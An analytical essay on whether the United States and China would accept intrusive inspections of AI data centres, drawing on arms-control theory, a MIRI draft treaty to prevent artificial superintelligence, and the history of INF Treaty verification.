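# Whether the United States and China would accept the most intrusive AI inspections

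## What the most intrusive AI inspections would involve and why states object

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit how states develop artificial intelligence (AI). Most depend on verification, a way for each state to check that the others comply. States can do part of the checking from a distance with their own satellites, sensors and spies, which diplomats call national technical means. The rest requires intrusive inspection, in which foreigners or their instruments get physical or digital access to sites, equipment, records or staff that the host would rather keep off limits. The United States and China have the most AI computing power, so they would face the heaviest inspections.

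Agreements to limit military competition are uncommon in any field. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 of them since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Monitoring under these agreements ranges from little more than self-reporting to extensive inspection.

### What there is to inspect

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, starts as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. Developers use thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, to run a program that adjusts the numbers step by step until the model predicts the data it is given well. This computation is called the training run, and its size is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies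 them has the model.

The chips sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast internal networks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of chips working for several months. The same chips can also run finished models for customers, so a foreign government cannot tell what a data centre is being used for just from knowing that it is full of chips.

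The *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, lists three things an inspector would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. Each requires a more intrusive inspection than the last. Chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors can count them. Their use is harder to establish. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that inspectors could reliably classify the chips' work from outside measurements such as power consumption if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise it, though a temporary look at the code might help. To learn what a model can do, someone has to test the model itself.

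### The heaviest measures and what each would expose

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology form of inspection that could start at once. International inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Most of the more refined tools need years of development, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for them. This complicates consent, because the sooner an agreement has to work, the more it must rely on letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

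Continuous monitoring goes further, with inspectors or instruments stationed permanently at a site or its gates. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes a nuclear precedent in which American inspectors sat outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians checked a plant in Utah. A resident team at a data centre would see much more than a chip count. According to Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), a monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

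Challenge inspections take place at short notice, on suspicion, at sites that the host need not have declared. Existing treaties differ in whether the host can delay or reject a request. The most intrusive form removes that right, so a state could not protect a site by leaving it undeclared. Inspectors could visit an intelligence agency's computing centre that had nothing to do with a banned training run, and the visit would reveal the centre's purpose even if the suspicion proved false. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and two American–Soviet missile treaties as precedents for combining national technical means with inspections of roughly this type.

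Digital access gives inspectors the most valuable material. In one method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done. The inspecting side checks the entries, perhaps by re-running some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and then works out whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough to hide a violation. Inspectors could learn from the logs how often a laboratory experiments and on what scale, and from the code what methods it uses. If they could copy the weights, they would have the finished model itself.

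The main attraction of interviews and whistleblower programmes is that they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues rate them as relatively simple but of uncertain effect, since much depends on how many people know of a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Interviews are also hard to confine to one subject. Inspectors can agree to cover a screen or lock a room, but an engineer who answers questions about one training run knows about the others too.

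### Three objections

Governments can object to these inspections on grounds of sovereignty, military secrecy and commercial secrecy. The sovereignty objection is that a foreign official or an international secretariat would decide who may enter, which building they inspect and when. The military objection is that inspectors could learn something useful for war or espionage, and the commercial objection is that they could learn something a rival could copy.

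Governments and companies rarely separate these objections, but they require different remedies. A sealed instrument that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would answer both secrecy objections, but a government that rejects any foreign instrument on its soil would still reject it. The history of arms control shows a similar mix of objections. Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control for much of the Cold War, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts, and the agreements of the early 1970s avoided them by relying on satellites and other intelligence.

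Iraq, a case described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), is an unusually clear example of military secrecy because it turned out to have no banned weapons to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A thorough search had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to those sites, which American officials took as proof of guilt.

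The American government has had the same worry about its own sites. In minutes quoted by Vaynman, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues in 1988 that they would have to balance the intrusiveness they demanded of the Soviet Union against its effect on American security. Any government faces this tradeoff when inspections are reciprocal, because it must accept the same inspections it demands of others.

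Military and commercial objections overlap more for AI than they did for missiles. Private companies built most of the leading American models, and stolen weights would serve a foreign army as well as a foreign competitor. Ben Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that states worry that others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry that competitors will obtain the insights behind their lead.

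### Four degrees of acceptance

A government can agree to inspections on paper and still refuse them in practice, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of acceptance. The first is signing, which shows that the leaders of the day want the agreement. The second is ratifying, which binds the state and, for a treaty in the United States, takes the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The third is letting inspectors into the rooms they ask to see, which Iraq often did not do. The fourth is continuing when relations sour. Russia met the first three under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but not the fourth. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine in 2022. The fourth degree may matter most for AI, because a state that has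 shown its data centres to a rival for five years cannot take back what the rival learned.

### Safeguards and arms-control verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons policy, separates two kinds of nuclear inspection that writers on AI often treat as one when they borrow from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which the paper calls *intra*-state verification. The agency looks inside one country's civilian nuclear programme to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Arms-control verification is *inter*-state, meaning that rivals check each other against limits they have negotiated. They can agree on any protocol, from extremely intrusive to entirely remote.

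*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and its locations, and inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. Much of this would also work in a data centre, where chips can be counted, and Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI usually apply the IAEA model to computing power. The political setting would be less similar, because Washington and Beijing would be using safeguards methods on civilian buildings while each suspected the other of military intent. The fact that many countries tolerate IAEA inspectors in their power stations is therefore weak evidence that either government would let the other's nominees into its largest computing clusters.

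### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to give rivals enough access to catch cheating on arms limits because that access may reveal too much else. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals fail to limit their arms, is incomplete in their view, since a state could always prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access.

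They set this out in a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. The watching state detects secret arming with probability τ. If the other state stays closed, τ depends on spies and satellites alone; if it opens up, τ rises. The threat of losing the deal deters cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds. W − V is what the cheat gains by being newly armed rather than facing punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the surplus at risk multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and becomes obvious or because it fails and the watcher notices anyway. The right side is the temptation to cheat. A stronger temptation requires a higher τ, and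 the minimum τ required is the transparency requirement.

The second condition, the security requirement, is that the watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or arm against its exposed opponent, than keep the deal. This puts a ceiling on τ. A range of inspection schemes will satisfy both sides if the ceiling is above the minimum, but none will if it is below. The model also implies, surprisingly, that where inspection reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and detection never has to be perfect. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm, as the United States and China can.

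Inspections intrusive enough to deter cheating can expose more secrets than a state will accept, as an invented example shows. Suppose that cheating gains a state 2 if the other side misses it and loses it 3 if the other side catches it. With detection probability p, cheating yields 2(1 − p) − 3p on average, or 2 − 5p, which is negative once p exceeds 0.4. (In general, p must exceed G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L the loss.) Suppose also that the secrets exposed by inspection harm the host by 10p²; the square reflects an assumption that more intrusive inspections reach more damaging secrets. At p = 0.4, the host loses 1.6 from this exposure. If the agreement is worth 1 to the host, joining leaves it 0.6 worse off, so it refuses. It would accept inspection only up to a p of about 0.32, which is too low to deter cheating.

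A method that halves the exposure would make the deal acceptable to both sides. At p = 0.4, the host's loss from exposure falls to 0.8, leaving it a net gain of 0.2, and any p between 0.4 and about 0.45 works for both sides. The deal would also survive the full exposure if the agreement were worth 2. Raising the penalty from 3 to 5 would lower the threshold to about 0.29, where the host would lose only 0.82 even with the unimproved method. If satellites alone caught cheats more than 40% of the time, nobody would need to enter. The example is simplified because it treats exposure as a direct loss to the host, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model the harm comes from what the other side might do with the information.

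Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence fits the argument well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily detect one. They reached no limits on aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were, and the United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. During the Cold War, a 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but put more American secrets at risk. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending resulted from the difficulty of inspecting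 without exposing secrets.

### Why AI looks like a hard case

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the trade-off is worst where the activity being limited takes place in the same building as other secret work. AI fits that description because, as Daley points out, one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and they call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today.

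In 2023, Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, asked why some technologies pose the dilemma more sharply than others. They compared technologies on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, which is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and each inspection reveals more when integration is high. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft, and states have accepted close inspection. Warships are widely integrated but easy to distinguish, so rivals could count them from outside. Biotechnology, cyber weapons and drones are hard to distinguish and widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements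 on technologies of this kind, and they expected the same for AI.

Daley is less categorical. A large training run is a visible industrial event that needs chips, power and coordination, so in his view it falls uneasily between missile silos and laboratories. The pessimistic verdict looks too strong for detection, at least while the most capable models need huge clusters. It looks about right for disclosure, because permitted and secret work look the same from outside a cluster.

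### Other explanations for refusal

Several writers see an earlier obstacle, which is whether the rivals want a deal at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that opponents with hostile aims will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder claim that both sides must be open to a bargain before it is useful to discuss how to verify it without helping spies. Coe and Vaynman would reply that hostile intentions do not matter if monitoring exposes cheating at once and the other side can respond. That reply assumes that both sides gain from restraint, and Daley doubts that they always would in AI. If a temporary lead could become a lasting and decisive one, the leader would have little reason to accept even mutual warning, let alone limits.

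Nancy Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, argues that treating arms control as a mainly technical exercise neglects political relations between the leading powers. Her earlier history of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, is relevant to the threshold in the example above. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number according to how much uncertainty it would accept, not from a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley adds that better instruments may not settle such disputes over AI. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract more secrets from innocent data, so the host restricts what it hands over, doubts grow, and domestic opponents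 demand still more access.

Vaynman's later work suggests that the timing of negotiations matters as well as the technology. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that domestic upheaval in a rival state makes its intentions harder to read, and that this uncertainty can make intrusive inspection possible. In her account, adversaries who are sure of each other's bad faith sign no agreements. When they become less sure, cooperation is worth the risk, but only with heavy monitoring to guard against cheating.

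In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) also treat politics as the main factor. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose. The top three were all nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (59), New START (57) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (54). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although the weapons it bans are comparably dangerous. The researchers attribute the gap to the two superpowers having equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. For AI, they expect reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events, and they consider deep access to systems and training data much harder to carry out and to justify.

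## A draft treaty that would open American and Chinese data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts nearly all of these heavy measures into treaty language and applies them first to the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of MIRI published the draft in November 2025 and a conference version in July 2026. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds such a system with present methods. The drafters offer their text as an example for negotiators to rewrite and call many of its numbers guesses.

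Member states would run the agreement through an Executive Council and a technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body. The United States and China would be the Council's first two members. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft limits the size of training runs rather than the capabilities of models, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. The times below use the drafters' assumptions about the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres.

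| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to a week | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run | A week to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Members must prohibit the run, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine | Over 2 years | Over 3 hours |

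Developers had already trained models above the prohibition's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Members would also have to prevent any further training of these models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

For a training run in the middle band, the developer must show inspectors all of its training code and data before starting. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing, at the facility. A Chinese official could block an American company's medium-sized training run, and an American official could do the same in China.

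The rules on chips are just as strict. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would still own their chips, but each state would have 120 days to gather and register them. The state would then update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and destroy them only under supervision. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The drafters expect intelligence services to find sites with 10,000 chips or more, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Their timetable allows two years to locate the smallest clusters, despite the 120-day rule. In April 2026 MIRI was still examining whether covert training spread over many sites could undermine such restrictions.

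Both governments would accept continuous monitoring at declared sites. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work. If the monitoring cannot establish what the chips are doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, more efficient AI chips and ways to train outside monitored sites. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. In a later analysis, MIRI suggests that the computation needed to catch up with existing models may fall 60-fold each year, in which case the same model would take less than 2 × 10²² FLOP after one year. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people as well as machines.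 The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where former AI researchers work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

### Military computers and confidential information

Armed forces and intelligence agencies get no general exemption. The 16-chip rule depends on what a cluster could do, so agencies would have to declare even clusters they don't use for AI. In return, the technical body could rely on automated monitoring at sensitive sites and send fewer foreign inspectors. The drafters acknowledge that some agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that special treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

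This concession is weaker than it appears. The drafters warn that today's remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit, which is why they want people on site. If automated methods cannot give enough assurance about a military cluster, the general rule requires its chips to be switched off, and someone then has to check that they stay off.

The draft treaty protects confidential information best at the inspected site, where inspectors work under supervision, the host logs what they open, and they may not leave with data or storage devices. Protection is weaker beyond the site. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, built on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both governments, unfiltered, everything it receives or produces that is relevant to compliance. Developers must also give the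 technical body copies of their models on request. Another article bars governments from models they did not train unless the owner agrees, which gives model weights some protection. Training code has less protection, because American and Chinese inspectors have to read it to do their job and can remember what they read.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose an electrician leaves China and tells American officials that a hall in an aluminium smelter holds 10,000 undeclared AI chips. If they were H100s, they could finish a prohibited training run in about 28 hours. The drafters suggest sending inspectors to all smelters, which could hide chips because they already use enormous amounts of power. American officials would also have to consider being inspected themselves, since China could use every one of these steps against a site in Nevada.

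The United States and China would first disagree over evidence from whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The draft forbids members to punish whistleblowers and requires members to offer them asylum. A Chinese official would object on grounds of sovereignty, because China would be promising not to prosecute a citizen who took state secrets to a rival. An American official would worry about military secrecy, because China sits on the Council that weighs the evidence, and presenting it there could expose the source. The draft also counts cyber and signals intelligence among the national technical means that members promise not to obstruct, and it is unclear how far a government could go in defending its own classified networks. The drafters answer that intelligence gathering must respect international law and that the technical body must protect its sources. They mention cash rewards for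 whistleblowers but warn that these could look like paying people to betray their countries.

Washington could next ask Beijing to explain the hall. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The drafters halved the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and think even five may be too long. In this example, five days would be enough for four prohibited runs. Both sides would probably object on grounds of commercial secrecy, since an honest answer might name a company, its customers and its plans.

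If the answer does not satisfy Washington, the United States can request a challenge inspection, which the Council must approve by consensus. China could block it by voting no, so for the two states with the most chips the draft stops well short of the most intrusive form of challenge inspection. The veto addresses both officials' objection about sovereignty, though each would resent the other having it. The article on "Protective Actions" discourages governments from using the veto. It allows any member with credible evidence of a move towards ASI to respond, normally with sanctions first and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the site. The other members promise not to retaliate. An official who objects to foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty is unlikely to find military strikes more acceptable.

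If China votes yes, it has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the smelter. These searches matter more than the deadline, because trucking away 10,000 chips in a day would be hard to hide, but one person could walk out with the model weights on a few drives. Both officials would again object on sovereignty grounds, because foreigners would be stopping citizens in their own country. The drafters cite the vehicle checks under the INF Treaty as a precedent. They cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

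Choosing the team again raises the problems of military secrecy and, as in Iraq, spies among the inspectors. Under the draft, the accuser and the host must both approve the team, and the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people. This is sensible, but it gives the host another way to stall. The 24-hour deadline is realistic only if both governments have agreed on the names in advance.

Inspectors could quickly count the chips inside the hall, but they would need logs, code and probably interviews to find out what the chips had been doing. The Chinese official would invoke military secrecy if the hall turned out to be an army code-breaking centre, while the American official would more likely invoke commercial secrecy at a company's site in Nevada. The draft requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information. It also treats military computers more gently, but that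 would not help China much here, because the rule covers declared sites and failing to declare the hall was already a violation.

The inspectors report to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Both officials would ask who decides what is relevant, because once the material reaches the technical body, both governments receive it. A formal finding against China would apparently need China's vote, since the Council acts by consensus. In practice, each government would reach its own verdict from its own analysis, and the draft therefore provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts.

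The inspection in this example depends on Chinese cooperation in the vote, the choice of team and the finding. The resident inspectors at declared sites would be harder to obstruct, so the draft is most intrusive where a state has already admitted to having chips.

### The case that nothing lighter would work

The drafters argue that the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips. An agreement that monitored most countries but left out American or Chinese data centres would miss the places most able to train a dangerous model. They also reject letting governments list their chips voluntarily, because each government would assume that the other was leaving some out. They estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which suggests that a list based on official sales would convince nobody.

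The other reason is that secure monitoring built into chips, which could eventually replace many visits, is not ready. The drafters think it needs two to five more years of development, and then time to fit or replace chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) broadly agrees, rating physical inspection as usable now and as the method with the strongest precedent. But it notes that inspections take a great deal of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the strictest audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

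To explain why rivals would agree, Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The drafters believe a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments. In terms of the earlier worked example, their draft barely reduces the host's exposure, but they expect leaders to value the agreement far more.

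One difficulty with this argument is that a government that truly believed ASI would kill everyone would have no reason to build it in secret, so it would need little inspection. Heavy inspections make sense if each government is convinced of the danger but doubts that the other is. The drafters come close to saying this when they call the incentive to cheat illusory but still insist on catching cheats. Both governments could hold these views, and their doubt would resemble the uncertainty that Vaynman thinks makes intrusive inspection possible, but this is a narrow condition for a treaty to depend on.

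### The case that neither government would sign

The drafters concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development, and they repeated in the July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will was lacking.

The draft treaty would require more than inspection. Both countries would have to stop building better models, and whichever was ahead would give up more. A rival's inspector could block permitted work. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face military action afterwards. The drafters admit that these terms go beyond most precedents. The terms are meant to keep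 a state cooperating when relations worsen, but they make signing much harder, because a government would be staking its AI industry on an agreement with its main rival.

The drafters respond by proposing to go in stages. Washington and Beijing would start with a joint declaration and research on verification, then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, without weights or algorithms, and warn each other of large training runs. They would test inspection methods only in the third stage and bring in the full agreement in the fourth. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related MIRI text, notes that nuclear rules also developed through separate treaties. This is a plausible way to begin, but the early stages would reveal little about whether either side would accept the later ones, because a government can report where its data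 centres are and still refuse to let anyone inside.

Waiting also has a drawback, because a later agreement would have to give inspectors more access. The draft concentrates on new training runs because, in August 2025, the drafters did not think that running existing models could do much to advance ASI. They write that once models can automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what finished models are doing, which would require more invasive measures.

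### An agency without China

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025, Haydn Belfield imagines an International AI Agency that sets safety standards and checks compliance. He sees the appeal of including China, since every leading developer would then face the same rules. But he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American controls on chip exports, and Western fear of Chinese espionage.

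His inspections would also be much lighter. Special scrutiny would begin at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the size at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. Most checks would happen remotely, using methods that do not reveal what the chips are computing. Inspectors would come last, after years of shared testing and standards, and would visit only the largest clusters. They might only open randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. He points out that the IAEA took 13 years to settle its model inspection agreement.

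States would join to get chips, because members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. This could work well on countries that import their chips. It has less influence on the United States, whose companies design most of them, and its influence on China declines as Chinese factories improve. The MIRI draft also reserves chips for members, but it needs the United States and China to join from the start.

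Belfield leaves open the possibility of inspections between rivals. He also proposes a joint AI project run by the United States and its allies, and suggests that it could one day become the main site for arms-control monitoring under "a new START for AI". He would exclude China from the project because he considers the risk of theft unacceptable, but China might receive evidence that the project was not a threat. This would give China a limited way to check some American data centres. He says much less about what China would open in return. Unless China opened its own data centres, the United States would still depend on its own intelligence to know what they were doing.

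## The INF Treaty: inspection anywhere, proposed and then declined

The INF Treaty, which MIRI's drafters cite as a precedent for searching vehicles, is also a rare case of a government demanding the right to inspect anywhere and then withdrawing the demand after its rival agreed. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The most important was the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and was hard to count from space because it moved around on a launch vehicle.

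### A demand that Moscow accepted

On 12 March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva proposed resident inspectors at missile factories and short-notice visits to any suspect site. The draft treaty at that time let each side keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, according to *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), an internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Inspectors would therefore have had to look for illegal missiles in a country that still had legal ones.

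The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that under the plan, the host country would have no right to refuse a visit. About 200 foreign inspectors would also live in each country, spread over six to 14 facilities. An American official acknowledged that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. He said the United States would then ask to see KGB headquarters, so he expected both sides to hold back.

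Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package. In the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987), published four days after the proposal, Secretary of State George Shultz admitted that verification was easy to talk about but that "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, thought the United States would gain on balance because the Soviet Union, as the more closed society, had more to reveal. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, saw no point in searching for hidden weapons. He argued that inspectors could search many secret sites without ever being sure they had found everything, while Soviet inspectors searched American ones.

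When Shultz visited Moscow in April, Gorbachev responded by offering more thorough verification than the United States was prepared for, according to declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019). The Archive writes that Soviet acceptance of inspection at "any time and place" surprised the Americans. By August, Soviet negotiators were pressing for access to facilities that Western governments wanted to keep closed.

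Soviet negotiators were less accommodating when the two sides drafted the detailed inspection rules. They at first resisted short notice, arguing that a host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, they also assumed that inspectors would only count the missiles the host showed them. They gave way on both points, but only for listed sites. It is unknown whether the Soviet Union would have let Americans into KGB headquarters, because the United States withdrew the proposal for inspection anywhere before this was tested.

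### Washington withdraws

On 5 August 1987 Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, told defence reporters that inspection was among the most delicate parts of the agreement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) paraphrased him as saying that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American production plants was dividing the intelligence community and raising questions in the "minds of some of our allies". The plans under discussion had grown to include challenge inspections at two hours' notice and six resident teams of 100 people each. Parts of the intelligence community wanted exemptions.

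Reagan approved the retreat later that month. Officials cited opposition from intelligence agencies and European allies as the main reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*. The CIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications), the FBI and the Department of Energy (which builds nuclear weapons) opposed challenge inspections anywhere Soviet inspectors might see sensitive intelligence equipment or weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections of suspected American missile sites near their own sensitive bases.

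Some intelligence officials had never liked the idea. An internal CIA (1985) note to the agency's director asked why the United States would want limits so sweeping that it had to rely on inspecting sites in a large, hostile and secretive country.

Senators disagreed. Pete Wilson of California, a state with many defence plants, expected "a hellish problem" but still wanted inspections. Dale Bumpers of Arkansas said Congress would have to pass a new law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, but Pentagon officials doubted this. Neither newspaper report named a defence contractor among the objectors. Concern for private business came mainly from officials, who counted access to privately owned property among the drawbacks of the March proposal. The objections that changed American policy were about military secrecy and, for the allies, probably also about sovereignty.

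Officials had a second reason for the change. In July Gorbachev had agreed to give up all missiles of this class worldwide, rather than let each side keep 100 warheads. Under a total ban, a single SS-20 found anywhere would be a violation, and the factories and bases that supported such missiles would have to close. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency presents the wider ban as the reason Washington reconsidered. Washington then weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect Soviet sites against giving the Soviets access to American ones, and decided on something short of "anywhere, anytime".

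The officials who spoke in August ranked the wider ban second. Their account is more convincing, because the agency was writing for senators deciding on ratification and had good reason to suggest that the United States had given up nothing it still needed. But the ban did make the retreat acceptable. If each side had kept 100 warheads, Washington would have had to choose between protecting its secrets and having a treaty it could check.

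Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, was franker at the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, a week after the signing. The text of his speech is in the CIA file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no possibility of refusal, offered hope of ruling that out, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory "is not in our own interests".

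Nitze argued that the United States could accept the gap because hidden missiles would be of little use to the Soviet army, which could not test them, train crews to fire them or maintain bases for them without being noticed. Not everyone in Washington was satisfied. A newspaper report from February 1988 in the same file, citing unnamed sources, describes a Pentagon dispute over whether the Soviet Union had more SS-20s than the roughly 650 it had declared. Carlucci, by then defence secretary, had reportedly asked the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate.

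### What the two governments agreed

The final treaty allowed inspections only at listed places, where missiles and their equipment were or had been. The Federation of American Scientists, an American research group, published a count of the inspections carried out by June 1994:

| Inspection | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declarations | 117 | 34 |
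| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | Check that a site had given up its missiles | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Return to listed sites to look for missiles | 105 | 105 |

The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five, and 10 for the last five. By June 1994 both sides had used every inspection available to them. Resident monitoring at factories is counted separately.

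The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) explains that inspectors on short-notice visits named the site only after landing in the country. The host then had nine hours to get them there, and after the first hour it could not remove any banned item. Inspectors could stay for 24 hours, or 32 if the host agreed, and could look inside any structure or container big enough to hold a missile, a missile stage or a launcher. Reagan assured the Senate that the rules protected other military forces and sensitive intelligence sites.

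In a speech when inspections ended in 2001, an American ambassador who had worked on the treaty said the United States had carried out 540 inspections and the other side 311. International Information Programs, a State Department information service, published the speech. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side. Since 540 and 311 add up to 851, someone probably mistook the combined total for the American one.

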